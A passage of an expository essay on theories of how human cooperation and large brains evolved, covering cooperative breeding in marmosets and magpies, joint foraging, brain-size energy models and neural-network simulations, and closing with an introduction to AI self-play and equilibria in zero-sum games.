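Burkart and colleagues proposed such an addition in 2009, starting from marmosets and tamarins. Infants of these monkeys climb onto a new carrier by themselves, and no carrier takes one by force. Adults who find food often call to announce it and then offer it to others. Group members don't appear to punish a helper who does too little. Burkart and colleagues infer that these monkeys have proactive prosociality, a wish to help unasked.

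This willingness seems to extend to something like teaching. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* (Hrdy and Burkart, 2020) describes golden lion tamarins in Brazil, whose helpers supply up to 90 per cent of the young's diet near the end of weaning. At first, an adult calls a youngster to take prey from its hands. Later, the adult calls the youngster to where prey is hiding and waits nearby while the youngster digs it out.

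Marmosets and tamarins have little understanding of other minds with which to combine this generosity. A marmoset can follow another's gaze, for instance, without registering what the other sees. Human ancestors started with an ape's understanding, and Burkart and colleagues think that the same wish to help would have transformed what they did with it:

| What apes can do already | What a wish to help would add |
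|---|---|
| Recognise what another is trying to do | Regular help in doing it |
| Work out what another knows, mostly when competing | Deliberate teaching |
| Object to getting less than another (disputed) | Objecting when somebody else gets less |
| Learn signs and gestures, used mostly for requests | Using them to inform others |
| Grasp simple mental states | Sharing those states, and so shared intentionality |

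Marmosets and tamarins did better than capuchins and squirrel monkeys on social tasks such as learning from others and solving problems together, but not on other tasks, including tests of patience and self-control. Burkart and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivation and tolerance, which let the animals show more of the ability they have. On this account, helping does not make a species cleverer. Hare argued that tolerance is of little use without self-control, but these monkeys are some evidence that this isn't always true.

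Burkart and colleagues also interpret dogs and the Russian farm foxes differently. They point out that both belong to families of cooperative breeders, and suggest that domestication amplified existing social skills. But the tame and control foxes came from the same species, so the species' breeding system can't explain why one line followed gestures better than the other.

### Testing for unasked generosity

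Burkart, Fehr and colleagues (2007) let common marmosets give food to another marmoset while getting nothing themselves. The marmosets did so even when the recipient had not begged and had no way to repay them. They were as generous to unrelated animals as to relatives, and did not favour the companions they usually preferred. Chimpanzees in comparable experiments pulled in food for themselves regardless of whether a companion got some too. Given a similar choice, two-year-old children more often chose the option that also fed the companion.

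The contrast is less clear in other species. Capuchins, whose mothers get occasional help, showed some generosity, but stopped when the partner's reward was unequal to their own. In one experiment, cotton-top tamarins preferred to feed partners who had fed them, which looks more like an exchange of favours than generosity. In another, they did not give food to their long-term mates. According to Tomasello and colleagues, chimpanzees sometimes help others get food, but only when the helpers have no chance of getting it themselves.

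These experiments used different methods, so a larger team led by Burkart (2014) tested 15 primate species, including humans, with the same procedure, the group service test. In this test, an animal can operate a device that brings food within its companions' reach but not its own. If the animal keeps doing so, but stops when there is no food or when a barrier keeps the others from getting any, it is probably acting for their benefit.

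Across 15 species, the amount of allomaternal care was the best predictor of how readily a species provided food, according to Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016), in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*. They call this the most convincing evidence for the hypothesis so far, but point out that all the cooperative breeders in the sample apart from humans were marmosets and tamarins. These monkeys could have inherited their generosity from one common ancestor. The sample therefore contains something closer to two independent cases of cooperative breeding, and one of them is humans, the species the hypothesis is meant to explain.

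Horn and colleagues looked for a third case among birds. Azure-winged magpies live in colonies in East Asia, and both relatives and non-relatives help at the nest. They tested nine captive magpies in two groups, using a seesaw outside the aviary with a perch inside. When a bird landed on the perch, the board tipped and food slid down to the wire. In training, the food arrived in front of the perch, but in the test it arrived at the far end, out of the bird's reach, and stayed available only while the bird remained on the perch.

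By the last two test sessions, the magpies were delivering food to a companion in 98 per cent of trials in one group and 96 per cent in the other. Landings fell off when the board was empty, and also when a fine net covered the food. The researchers repeated the test some time later without further training:

| Trials in which a bird landed on the perch | Food on the board | Empty board |
|---|---|---|
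| Group of five | 92% | 12% |
| Group of four | 98% | 20% |

The providers usually landed first and then waited for another bird to come, so they were not responding to a hungry companion at the wire. Earlier experiments had tested two other members of the crow family, neither of which breeds cooperatively. Ravens were indifferent to helping, and jackdaws fed a partner only after it had shown interest in the food.

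However, five of the nine birds gave nearly all the food, and the quickest of them may have left the rest no chance to take part. Across all nine, the difference between the test and the controls just missed statistical significance at first, and the difference from the empty-board control became significant only in the repeat. A bird that gave food on one trial could also receive some on the next, so the test doesn't rule out that the birds expected something in return. The comparison also includes only one helpful species and two unhelpful ones, which faced different tests, so it is weak support for a claim about birds in general. Still, the magpie results are the first evidence that the link between shared care and generosity might hold outside the primates.

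### What Thornton and McAuliffe dispute

Thornton and McAuliffe criticised the whole chain of reasoning in 2015, Burkart and van Schaik replied, and Thornton and colleagues responded in 2016. The critics first ask why caring for another's infant should require a general wish to help. Hormones and signals from the young lead parents to feed their offspring, and a helper at the nest could rely on the same mechanisms, which would not make it generous to adults.

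They also doubt that marmosets and tamarins are generous outside the laboratory. In the wild, these monkeys give food almost entirely to the young, who usually take it after begging and often meet resistance. Food passes between wild adults mostly when the dominant female steals it. Burkart and van Schaik replied that a tenth of food donations among captive marmosets were between adults, but the conference abstract they cited does not contain that figure.

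The experiments and the field reports could both be right. Marmosets may have an impulse to feed adults that they seldom act on when food is scarce. But the cooperative breeding explanation depends on the impulse to feed infants extending to adults, and there is little evidence of this in wild marmosets.

Burkart and van Schaik also expect tolerant animals to learn more from one another. Thornton and colleagues object that copying can be unreliable, so animals should copy only when it benefits them. Meerkats, for example, teach their young to handle difficult prey such as scorpions. Banded mongooses also breed cooperatively, but they eat slow or motionless prey, and there is no evidence that they teach. In captive experiments, marmosets and tamarins did not differ detectably from capuchins in social learning, and in the wild they seem to do less of it. Thornton and colleagues also argue that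 no one has yet shown a knowledgeable monkey or ape acting to help another learn. If they are right, the tamarins' calls are only suggestive evidence of teaching.

In their reply, Burkart and van Schaik accepted that shared care is not especially demanding cognitively, and said their hypothesis might apply only to primates. They now argue that shared care requires tolerance and generosity, which improve social performance as a side effect.

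The concession is smaller than it sounds, because the 2009 paper had already said that cooperative breeders have no special need for greater cognitive skill. But it does show how much the cooperative breeding explanation relies on cognitive abilities that apes already have. If apes lack the reflexive thinking that the toddlers with the toy cow showed, the side effects of generosity will not produce it. Planer thinks Burkart and colleagues face this problem as much as anyone.

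### A combination found in one species

Burkart and colleagues explain shared intentionality by two ingredients that had to come together. Setting out the possible combinations shows why this is hard to test:

| | Mothers get little or no help | Many helpers |
|---|---|---|
| **Monkey's understanding of minds** | Macaques: no unasked giving in experiments | Marmosets: unasked giving in experiments, little grasp of what others see |
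| **Ape's understanding of minds** | Chimpanzees: good at reading rivals, seldom share | Humans: shared intentionality |

Only humans occupy the last cell, and humans also hunt large animals, talk and live among strangers. Any of these traits might be the missing cause or a result of it. Thornton and colleagues ask how anyone could test a hypothesis that applies only to humans, and want a mathematical model of its costs, benefits and predictions before the argument continues.

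The marmoset result may also be misleading. Planer notes that members of a marmoset group are usually very closely related. Marmosets are also genetic chimeras, carrying some of a sibling's cells. An animal surrounded by close kin will usually help a relative by feeding whoever is nearest, which might explain why the marmosets in the experiment did not discriminate. Human ancestors did not live in such closely related groups, so the same amount of help with infants need not have made them as generous.

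Burkart and colleagues suggest some indirect tests of the hypothesis. Individual capuchins or chimpanzees that are more generous should also do better on social tasks. Longer childhoods and care for disabled group members should appear in the fossil record before brains of modern size, symbolic art and language. Both predictions could fail, so the hypothesis is testable, but neither prediction is specific to it. A long childhood followed by language would fit almost any account in which cooperation evolved early.

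Chimpanzees raised partly by humans are the closest thing to an experimental test of the hypothesis, because they have an ape's mind but several responsive carers. Hrdy and Burkart report that these chimpanzees become keener to help than wild ones and point at things they want, which wild apes almost never do. They don't learn to speak, and Tomasello and colleagues add that they don't point to help a partner with a joint task. Upbringing can evidently bring out some of the traits the hypothesis predicts within a single lifetime. But human carers also gesture constantly and reward responses they like, so the effect may depend more on the carers being human than on how many there are.

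### Babies who had to please

Sarah Hrdy, an anthropologist who co-wrote the 2009 paper, thinks much of the change began with the infant's experience, which the helpers' route largely leaves out. A great ape mother is so devoted that she will carry even a dead infant for days. Hrdy and Burkart argue that once mothers depended on helpers, their commitment became more conditional. A mother with poor support might give up on a weak baby, and a healthy baby still had to compete with an older child who was not yet feeding itself.

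Babies could influence the outcome by smiling at people other than their mothers, making noises that carried, and looking robust. Human newborns are 10 to 14 per cent fat, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for chimpanzees. Among the Aka, hunter-gatherers of Central Africa, a young child forms attachments to six people on average. Each responds to slightly different things, and the child learns what works with each person.

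Hrdy and Burkart distinguish two stages in this process. Within one lifetime, carers' responses reward an infant for attending to what others want, which brings out abilities that apes have but rarely use. Over many generations, infants who find this easy survive more often, so selection improves these abilities. The second stage gives the infants' route an advantage over the helpers' route, because it includes selection for better social understanding as well as for a new motive.

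Some of the best evidence comes from marmosets, whose infants produce long strings of babble. The babbling peaks around weaning, when helpers provide most food, and adults are more likely to approach an infant that babbles. Asif Ghazanfar and his team separated marmoset twins from their parents for 40 minutes a day over two months. One twin heard recorded parental calls whenever it called, while the other got less consistent answers. The twin that got more consistent answers developed adult calls sooner.

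Human babies start to babble at five to seven months, about when hunter-gatherer helpers begin to give them food. This timing suggests a link, and the marmoset experiment shows that responsive adults speed up vocal development. But the recordings in that experiment imitated parents, and a single attentive mother could presumably have had the same effect. The infants' route still needs evidence that several carers make an infant better at reading people than one carer does.

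One study comes a little closer. Five-year-olds had to explain a computer game to an unseen partner, and they spent longer on it if they believed the partner was a toddler. Children who had spent more days in day care before the age of four adjusted more to the partner's supposed age. Day care provides playmates as well as carers, so it is hard to say which made the difference.

Hrdy and Burkart also trace concern for reputation to the same source. A child who wants approval and can imagine how she looks to others has reason to manage the impression she makes. Marmosets do not help more when somebody is watching, perhaps because they can't imagine how they appear to others. Hrdy and Burkart call their reconstruction "inevitably speculative", and this part of it is only distantly connected to the evidence from babbling monkeys.

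Rivalry also plays a larger part here than the phrase "cooperative breeding" suggests, because infants compete for the care that the carers cooperate to provide. Babies who compete with their siblings for an aunt's attention benefit from reading her mood correctly, whether or not they wish her well. Hrdy and Burkart accept that a talent for ingratiation can serve selfish ends as easily as fair ones.

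### Foraging with partners

Michael Tomasello and his colleagues argue that the decisive selection pressure acted on adults. Their interdependence hypothesis is that humans came to depend on food they could get only by working together, first by scavenging large carcasses and later by hunting. They model this as a stag hunt in which the consequences of failure became more serious. Chimpanzees can risk being optimistic about their partners, because they lose little when a monkey hunt fails and can eat plentiful fruit instead. Once a failed hunt meant going hungry, foragers had to agree on a plan before they set out.

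They also had to divide the food afterwards. The rope-pulling experiments showed that chimpanzees tend not to cooperate when one animal can take all the food. Three-year-old children given the same kind of task cooperated whether the food was in one pile or two. In another experiment, children shared more equally after working together than after working side by side, but working together made no difference to how chimpanzees shared.

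Dependence on partners gives a forager a reason to help them even between hunts. Tomasello and colleagues express it with a rule resembling the one biologists use for kin. Helping pays when

*sB* > *C*

where *B* is the benefit to the partner, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *s* is the helper's stake in that partner, meaning how much the helper's own success depends on having the partner alive and well. If keeping a partner alive will eventually bring a forager 1.3 additional offspring, it is worth a sacrifice of up to 1.3, however little the partner does in return beyond turning up for the next hunt. A forager would still prefer somebody else to do the helping. As Tomasello and colleagues point out, kin selection has the same difficulty.

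People chose good partners again, so selection favoured individuals who shared, communicated and kept their commitments. Wrangham's objection to this kind of argument is that a strong bully could simply take the food. Tomasello and colleagues suppose that a few hungry foragers who were used to driving other carnivores off a carcass could have done the same to a greedy companion. In their account, as modern humans formed larger, competing groups, the temporary "we" of a hunting party became a lasting "we", with conventions and norms that bound strangers too. Children start to enforce norms on others only after the age of three, well after they can work towards a joint goal.

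In 2012 Tomasello and colleagues accepted that shared care had made humans more tolerant and better disposed to one another, but they did not think it could have led humans to form joint plans. In their view, chimpanzees that became cooperative breeders would not automatically acquire shared intentionality, because minding infants does not require partners to work out who will do what.

In a comment published with the paper, Kristen Hawkes, the anthropologist behind the grandmother hypothesis, doubted that the stag hunt describes what early foragers did. A chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey can come back to the figs, and scavengers don't risk the marrow in a bone escaping. Her stronger objection was that children show the skills of shared intentionality years before they could join a hunt. It is odd for these skills to appear in babies if selection favoured them for hunting,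 but Hrdy's account predicts it.

### Combining the two accounts

Tomasello first explained the early appearance of these skills by saying that adult skills take time to mature. He later found this inadequate, because children have the skills so long before they need them as adults. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera (2017), in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, therefore accept much of the account based on infants' competition for care. They think it explains why babies share attention, which joint foraging can't, but that joint foraging is still needed to explain how adults negotiate, plan and found institutions.

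They trace the early skills through a baby's first year. From about six weeks, babies smile at people from a distance, and soon they take turns exchanging sounds and expressions. At around nine months, they combine this pleasure in sharing feelings with an understanding of others' goals and perceptions, which all great apes have. They then begin to show people things and, around their first birthday, to point at objects just because they are interesting. This behaviour wins the affection of busy adults. Children later use the same skills with their playmates, and adults use them to get food. Because practice helps, the demands of adult life also favour children who start early.

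As evidence, Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera cite findings that infants share attention and communicate more readily with adults than with other infants. This fits the idea that the skills evolved to attract care. But the same pattern would also appear if adults were easier to interact with, since a nine-month-old is a less capable partner than an adult.

Planer reads this sequence as an account of the order in which things evolved, and raises two problems for it. One concerns the gap between human and ape abilities. If shared attention requires thinking about what another thinks of one's own thoughts, a baby can't produce it by combining a wish to share feelings with the kind of understanding other apes also have. The account would also have to explain where the new ability came from.

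Planer's other objection is about the adults. Babies gain by sharing attention only if it makes adults fonder of them. But sharing attention requires two people who can do it, and on this account babies could do it before adults could. Even if an adult only had to notice that she and the baby were looking at the same thing, it is unclear why this would have made her fond of the baby, or how that fondness would have benefited her. Planer thinks the response makes more sense in people who already worked together, because those who attend to the same things are easier to predict, which makes it useful to like them. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera can't use this explanation, because in their account shared attention comes before that kind of teamwork.

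The problem is less serious for the earliest steps. Newborn chimpanzees gaze into their mothers' eyes and soon smile at them, according to Hrdy and Burkart, so ape mothers may have responded to smiles long before there were helpers. A baby who smiled at her aunt could have exploited this existing response. That might explain how babies came to share feelings with more people, but it does not explain why an adult would be charmed when a baby points at a bird.

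Planer's solution is to reverse the order. Adults first learned to share goals and attention because they foraged together. They probably learned this through ordinary behavioural flexibility, since the ability is of little use to someone who alone has it. Selection then made the skills easier to acquire, including some capacity for reflexive thinking, which helps partners make themselves understood and look after their reputations. Shared care began to favour children who developed the skills early only after that, when adults could respond in kind and were disposed to like it.

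This avoids both problems, but Planer still has to explain how apes became able to think reflexively. His answer is that adult foragers had a use for it. That is a better reason than babies had, although a useful ability won't necessarily evolve. No fossil or artefact shows whether adults or infants shared attention first. On his account, cooperative breeding explains the age at which these skills appear but not why they exist, which is much less than Burkart or Hrdy claims for it.

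He also asks why babies evolved such a demanding way of getting care, when they could have grown plumper or prettier, or smelled nicer, without developing the brain for social understanding so early. He answers that a child who shares attention also learns words, techniques and facts about the world from the adult, so the same skills bring both care and knowledge. If so, shared care may have mattered as much for giving children more people to learn from as for the food and protection those people provided.

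## Weighing cooperation against rivalry as causes of large brains

Shared infant care and self-domestication would both have made people more cooperative, but their advocates date them about 1.7 million years apart. Burkart and colleagues place extensive help with infants in early *Homo*, around two million years ago, before most of the growth in the human brain. Wrangham places the start of self-domestication shortly before 300,000 years ago, after most of that growth, so it can't explain why human brains became large. If anything, self-domestication should have made them smaller, since domesticated animals tend to have small brains. Shared care is therefore the cooperative explanation to weigh against rivalry.

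### Whether one change led to the other

Wrangham rejects cooperative breeding as the cause of self-domestication mainly because of the timing. If it had tamed humans two million years ago, Neanderthals and other human species should also have the skeletal signs of domestication, but only *Homo sapiens* is known to have them. He also doubts that sharing infant care reliably makes males less aggressive. Male tamarins get on well and show little sign of a dominance hierarchy, but wolves also raise their young together, and they have a clear hierarchy and often aggressive males.

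He allows that shared care might help to explain a milder decline in aggression across the whole genus. The two accounts could then describe successive stages:

1. About two million years ago, mothers came to rely on helpers. People became more tolerant, and births came close enough together for larger brains to be sustainable.
2. Over the next million and a half years or so, brains grew and language presumably improved.
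3. About 300,000 years ago, people in one lineage could talk well enough to plan the killing of violent men, and reactive aggression declined further.

This order would help Wrangham answer the objection that people had to become tolerant before they could develop complex language, because shared care would already have made them more tolerant. But Neanderthals descended from the same early *Homo* and should have inherited the same tolerance, so the order doesn't explain why only one branch went on to self-domesticate.

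The stages are also hard to fit together. Wrangham's argument starts with alpha males who take what they want by force, whereas the males in Burkart's scenario had been hunting together and sharing meat for well over a million years. Burkart and colleagues add that the difference in body size between the sexes was already smaller in early *Homo* than in *Australopithecus afarensis*, which usually suggests less fighting between males. Wolves combine shared care with a strict hierarchy, so both accounts could be right. But the more tolerant those early males were, the less aggression there was for executions to reduce.

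Wrangham acknowledges the simpler possibility that aggression declined only once, early and throughout the genus, and that this decline had nothing to do with the later changes in the face.

### An energy budget for the brain

Dates can't show what people used their larger brains for. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) addresses this by calculating how large a brain would evolve if people used it to solve different kinds of problems.

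The model follows a female from birth. At each age she has an energy budget that depends on her body size, and she divides the energy available for growth between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Maintaining a kilogram of brain takes about ten times as much energy as maintaining a kilogram of ordinary body tissue. Part of the brain's energy goes into learning and remembering skills, which help her get more energy for growth or offspring. The model calculates which way of dividing energy over a lifetime leaves the most descendants, given what everyone else is doing.

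She uses her skills on four kinds of challenge, and the researchers varied how often she meets each one:

| Challenge | Example | Effect on brain size of replacing ecological challenges with it | Share in the best fit for *Homo sapiens* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | (baseline) | 60% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | Smaller | 30% |
| Competitive, between individuals | Outsmarting one other person | Larger or smaller, depending on how learning pays off | About 0% |
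| Competitive, between groups | Two people outsmarting another two | Usually smaller | 10% |

With the best-fitting mix, the model predicts an adult female brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.3. It also gets the lengths of childhood and adolescence roughly right.

The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers adjusted three independent proportions to fit two numbers, adult brain mass and adult body mass. Many of the energy costs come from measurements, but the researchers found the mix by trying every combination and keeping the one that fit best. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) add that several other values, including the cost of learning, were chosen by hand to make the growth curves roughly fit.

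The combinations that failed are more informative. Frequent competition between individuals never produced both a human-sized brain and a human-sized body. McElreath (2018) explains why in *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary published with the model. When foragers become cleverer, nuts stay as hard to crack as before, but rivals become harder to beat. If everyone's skill increases, nobody gets much more food, yet everyone has a larger brain to feed. Bodies shrink because energy is scarce, and in some runs it becomes better to stop investing in brains and breed early.

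This is a serious problem for the Machiavellian arms race. The model does produce arms races in brain size, but they end in cycles or collapse because individuals can't sustain them. But skills in the model serve only to obtain energy, and its population is entirely female, so it can't represent a male who gains offspring, but no food, by outwitting his rivals for mates. The figure of about 0 per cent is therefore evidence against rivalry over food, but it is little evidence either way about rivalry over mates.

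### Why cooperation shrinks brains in the model

Cooperation reduces brain size because a forager can rely on her partner's skills and develop her own less.

Suppose a forager with *s* units of skill gathers 10√*s* units of food, and maintaining each unit of skill uses one unit of food. Alone, she does best with 25 units of skill, which bring in 50 units of food and leave her 25 after maintenance. Now suppose two foragers combine their skills and each receives 10√(*s*₁ + *s*₂) units of food. Once their combined skill reaches 25, a forager who adds another unit uses more food to maintain it than she gains from it. If they contribute equally, each stops at 12.5 units, half the skill of the lone forager.

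Both are better off than they would be alone, with a net 37.5 units of food each. But they would net 50 each if both acquired 50 units of skill. Neither does, because each bears the full burden of acquiring her own skill but shares the benefit with her partner. The game is therefore mixed-motive, even though the partners are working together against nature. If they shared the burden as well as the benefit, they would choose more skill in this example, though with a different formula they might still limit how much they acquire.

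González-Forero and Gardner find support for the effect in living animals. Some cooperatively breeding birds and mammals have smaller brains than their relatives. Naked mole rats are the most specialised cooperative breeders among the mole rats and have the smallest brains for their size.

None of this contradicts the argument that shared care made large brains possible. Cooperation in the model is between individuals of the same age, each of whom could rely on the other's skills. A toddler fed by her grandmother gets energy for her brain at an age when she couldn't find enough food herself, however clever she was. The help ends when she grows up, so she still benefits from her own skills as an adult. González-Forero and Gardner note that allomaternal care is correlated with larger brains across mammals, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report that human-sized brains evolve in the model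 only if mothers or others provide substantial care.

### Where culture comes in

Human-sized brains also require weakly diminishing returns to learning, meaning that a forager keeps getting noticeably better at finding food as her skills increase. If she soon learned everything useful, a bigger brain wouldn't be worth the extra energy it uses. Culture could keep the returns from falling too quickly, because a girl who has mastered what she can work out for herself can go on learning from other people.

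The model does not include culture, so this connection is an interpretation of one of its assumptions. McElreath calls it speculative. He also warns that some of the model's predictions are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and that there is little data on how fast skills improve with age.

If the interpretation is right, "60 per cent ecological" is a misleading summary of what made brains grow. In the model, a woman digging up a tuber alone faces an ecological challenge, even if her aunt taught her where to dig. On this interpretation, tolerant teachers and attentive children were essential to brain growth, although the model does not count their interactions as cooperation.

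The model also predicts that earlier human species foraged more cooperatively, while later ones got most of their food through individual effort. In Tomasello's account, by contrast, collaboration became more important over time. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles acknowledge that the prediction seems to conflict with observation, since cooperative feeding varies a good deal even among chimpanzees.

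The comparison with Neanderthals is more plausible. The model fits them best with 80 per cent ecological and 20 per cent cooperative problems, so *Homo sapiens* would have worked with partners twice as often (30 per cent of the time against nature and 10 per cent against other groups). In the model, Neanderthals' slightly larger brains result from more solitary problem-solving. This would be consistent with the self-domestication hypothesis, in which *Homo sapiens* became the more cooperative species without needing a larger brain. But the researchers know of no data on how Neanderthals divided their time, so for now the percentages come only from fitting the model.

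### The 2024 revision

The original model calculated only the endpoint of evolution. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, followed the changes along the way, starting from ancestors with brains and bodies of about australopithecine size. The same two factors, the mix of challenges and the returns to learning, were enough to produce the adult brain and body sizes of six *Homo* species and, less accurately, those of *Australopithecus afarensis*.

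In the model, selection acted directly only on the number of mature ovarian follicles, which determines fertility. Brains grew without direct selection on their size because the genetic changes that gave females larger brains also tended to give them more follicles later in life. González-Forero concludes that large brains evolved as a by-product of selection for fertility.

Large brains are still useful in the model, but their benefit is indirect. Selection acts directly on a trait if changing it, with every other trait held fixed, changes the number of offspring. In the model, a larger brain increases skill, skill brings in energy, and energy supports follicles, so holding the follicle count fixed removes the brain's benefit from the calculation. When González-Forero includes these indirect effects, selection favours larger brains at first.

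The result also follows from how he built the model. In it, fertility depends only on follicles and the chance of surviving each year is constant, so greater cognitive ability doesn't help a female escape predators or protect her young. Song and van Schaik's evidence that larger-brained primates keep more of their young alive suggests that this assumption is wrong. González-Forero says that the model can be changed to include direct selection on cognitive ability, and that he has shown why large brains could have evolved but not why they did.

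The outcome also depended on the ancestors' starting body size. With the human mix of challenges, larger-bodied ancestors evolved human-sized brains, but small-bodied ones could lose their brains altogether. When every challenge was ecological, even small-bodied ancestors evolved large brains.

González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the predicted paths with fossils. The path to *Homo sapiens* fits fairly well, assuming each step in the model lasts about 11,500 years. In the model, Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* reach their full brain size much too early, and the brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. The model seems better at predicting final brain sizes than at showing how each species reached them.

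### Networks that learn whom to trust

Partners in the energy model can't refuse to work with a freeloader. Real people remember who let them down, and keeping track of this might itself require a larger brain. McNally, Brown and Jackson tested this idea in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* (2012), using a population of 50 small artificial neural networks that played games against one another and evolved over 50,000 generations.

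One game was the prisoner's dilemma, played over many rounds. The other was the **snowdrift game**, usually told as a story about two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Either can get out and shovel. Each would prefer the other to do it, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck. The payoffs in the simulation were:

| | Shovel | Stay in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
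| **Stay in the car** | 8, 2 | 1, 1 |

When few others cooperate, a player does better in a single round by cooperating, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation therefore settles at about a quarter of all moves (23 per cent in the simulation).

After each round, a network received two numbers, its own payoff and its opponent's, and used them to set the probability of cooperating next time. Between input and output it could have up to ten neurons for calculation and ten for memory. A network with none of these simply repeated its first move for ever. Mutations added and removed neurons, and every neuron carried a cost:

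fitness = average payoff per round − penalty for the number of neurons

More neurons could therefore spread only if they improved a network's results by more than the penalty for having them. The researchers measured selection for intelligence in each generation by checking whether networks with more neurons were fitter.

Selection for more neurons was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level expected in a single round. In a prisoner's dilemma population where everyone defects, a network can defect without any neurons. If everyone cooperates unconditionally, it gains little by remembering how others behaved. Memory is useful when the population includes both cooperators to find and cheats to avoid.

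Cooperation in the populations rose and fell in cycles. Networks that cooperated only with cooperators spread first, and cooperation became common. Unconditional cooperators could then do equally well with fewer neurons, so they increased. Their increase allowed defectors to spread, along with networks that cooperated at first and then cheated. Greater intelligence made the highs and lows of cooperation more extreme but didn't raise cooperation overall. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations with more neurons cooperated somewhat less on average.

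McNally and colleagues also found the kind of arms race that the Machiavellian account predicts. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence grew stronger as conditional strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move, became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, this happened only when at least half of all moves were already cooperative.

The simulation therefore supports both explanations. Intelligence evolved because it helped individuals cooperate, and it evolved further because some of them cheated. Selection for intelligence was weakest when behaviour was uniform, which suggests that a mixture of shared and conflicting interests favours intelligence more than harmony does. McNally and colleagues similarly conclude that very close relatives may all cooperate unconditionally, in which case none of them needs the intelligence to be selective. This is harder to reconcile with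 explanations of human intelligence that rely on generosity alone than with Hrdy's account, in which infants compete for care from helpers who might withhold it.

However, the simulation included no common-payoff or zero-sum game, so it doesn't show that mixed motives favor intelligence more strongly than either of those would. A choice between cooperating and defecting also leaves out much of what makes teamwork difficult. Two hunters who trust each other completely still have to work out who will drive the deer and who will wait in ambush, and that may require a lot of intelligence.

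The disagreement with the energy model is smaller than it appears. González-Forero and Gardner include realistic energy costs but leave out how people manage relationships. McNally and colleagues simulate simple relationships but use an abstract cost, so they can show when selection favours more neurons but not how heavy a brain would evolve. A model that included both relationships and realistic energy costs might give a different answer from either.

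### Diet and group size

Comparisons among living primates avoid some of these assumptions. If social life drives brain growth, species that live in larger groups should have larger brains, but if finding food drives it, diet should predict brain size better than group size does. González-Forero and Gardner cite a 2017 study by DeCasien, Williams and Higham titled *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*.

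Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, call the earlier results equivocal. They used a larger sample and methods designed to separate adaptation from shared ancestry, and found that both diet and sociality played a role.

A more basic reply is that neither correlation would identify the cause. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that large groups might favour large brains, but animals that evolved large brains for some other reason might also be able to live in larger groups. The same applies to diet, because a cleverer animal can find better food. McElreath compares the method to studying racing cars by plotting their engine size against their mass and shape. A car's parts have to work together, so the plot wouldn't reveal what the designers were trying to achieve.

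Group size is also a poor way to distinguish cooperation from rivalry. An animal in a larger group has more potential allies and more potential rivals, so a link between group size and brain size would fit both accounts equally well. The frequency of deception is a better measure for the Machiavellian account. Byrne and Corp reported in 2004 that deception is more frequent in primate species with a larger neocortex, the brain's outer layer. But this finding has the same problem with cause and effect, because a larger neocortex that evolved for finding fruit might also make an animal better at deceiving others.

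### What brain size says about cognition

All these arguments treat brain size as a measure of intelligence. Brain size is linked to self-control in primates, so the long-term growth in human brains is good evidence that cognition changed. *From fossils to mind* reports that brain size within the genus *Homo* grew from about 600 to 1,350 cubic centimetres.

But brain size doesn't show which abilities improved. The same paper reports that the cerebral cortex contains about a fifth of the brain's neurons but uses nearly 60 per cent of its energy. The cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the neurons and uses about 10 per cent of the energy. Two brains of equal volume could therefore differ considerably in their abilities and energy use. Brains also didn't grow in every human lineage. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* appeared later than some larger-brained species, yet had less than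 half the brain mass of *Homo sapiens*.

González-Forero and Gardner's model predicts that an adult needs about four terabytes of skill to obtain food, while a rough estimate of the human neocortex's storage capacity is 600 terabytes. Neither number is precise, but the gap leaves plenty of room for abilities unrelated to foraging.

The tests on children and chimpanzees also suggest that brain size and social skill need separate explanations, because the children outperformed the chimpanzees overall only on the social tasks, though a larger brain's advantages in handling objects may appear later in childhood. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that foraging could have made the brain large while cooperation shaped what it was good at. In their best-fitting model, people spend 40 per cent of their effort working with a partner, which would favour minds suited to teamwork even if it did not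 enlarge the brain.

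## Why zero-sum self-play works, and where its guarantee ends

People who train AI agents can choose the game and watch what their agents learn, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution to see which kinds of interaction mattered. Many of the best-known successes came from programs that played two-player zero-sum games against themselves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and learned through self-play to beat a leading program at each game.

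Self-play solves the problem of finding a suitable opponent. A beginner learns little from losing every game to a grandmaster or from beating someone who moves at random. In self-play, the learner plays a copy of itself, which is always at about the same level and improves whenever the learner does. No human has to mark the games, since the rules determine who has won. Two-player zero-sum games also provide a guarantee about opponents the learner has never met.

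### What an equilibrium guarantees

In the game where one animal hides food from another, the hider gains 1 if the searcher looks on the wrong side and loses 1 otherwise. If the hider puts the food on the left 70 per cent of the time, a searcher who notices can always look left, and the hider then loses an average of 0.4 per round (0.3 − 0.7).

If both animals choose each side with equal probability, neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Such a pair of strategies is an **equilibrium**, and the hider's average payoff in it, here 0, is the game's **value**. Other games have values that favour one side. In Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker, the first player loses an eighteenth of a chip per hand on average even if neither player makes a mistake.

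A hider who follows the equilibrium strategy gets at least the value on average, whoever is searching. For any other strategy, **exploitability** is how far below the value the worst possible opponent can push the result:

exploitability(*x*) = *v* − (the minimum of *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*)

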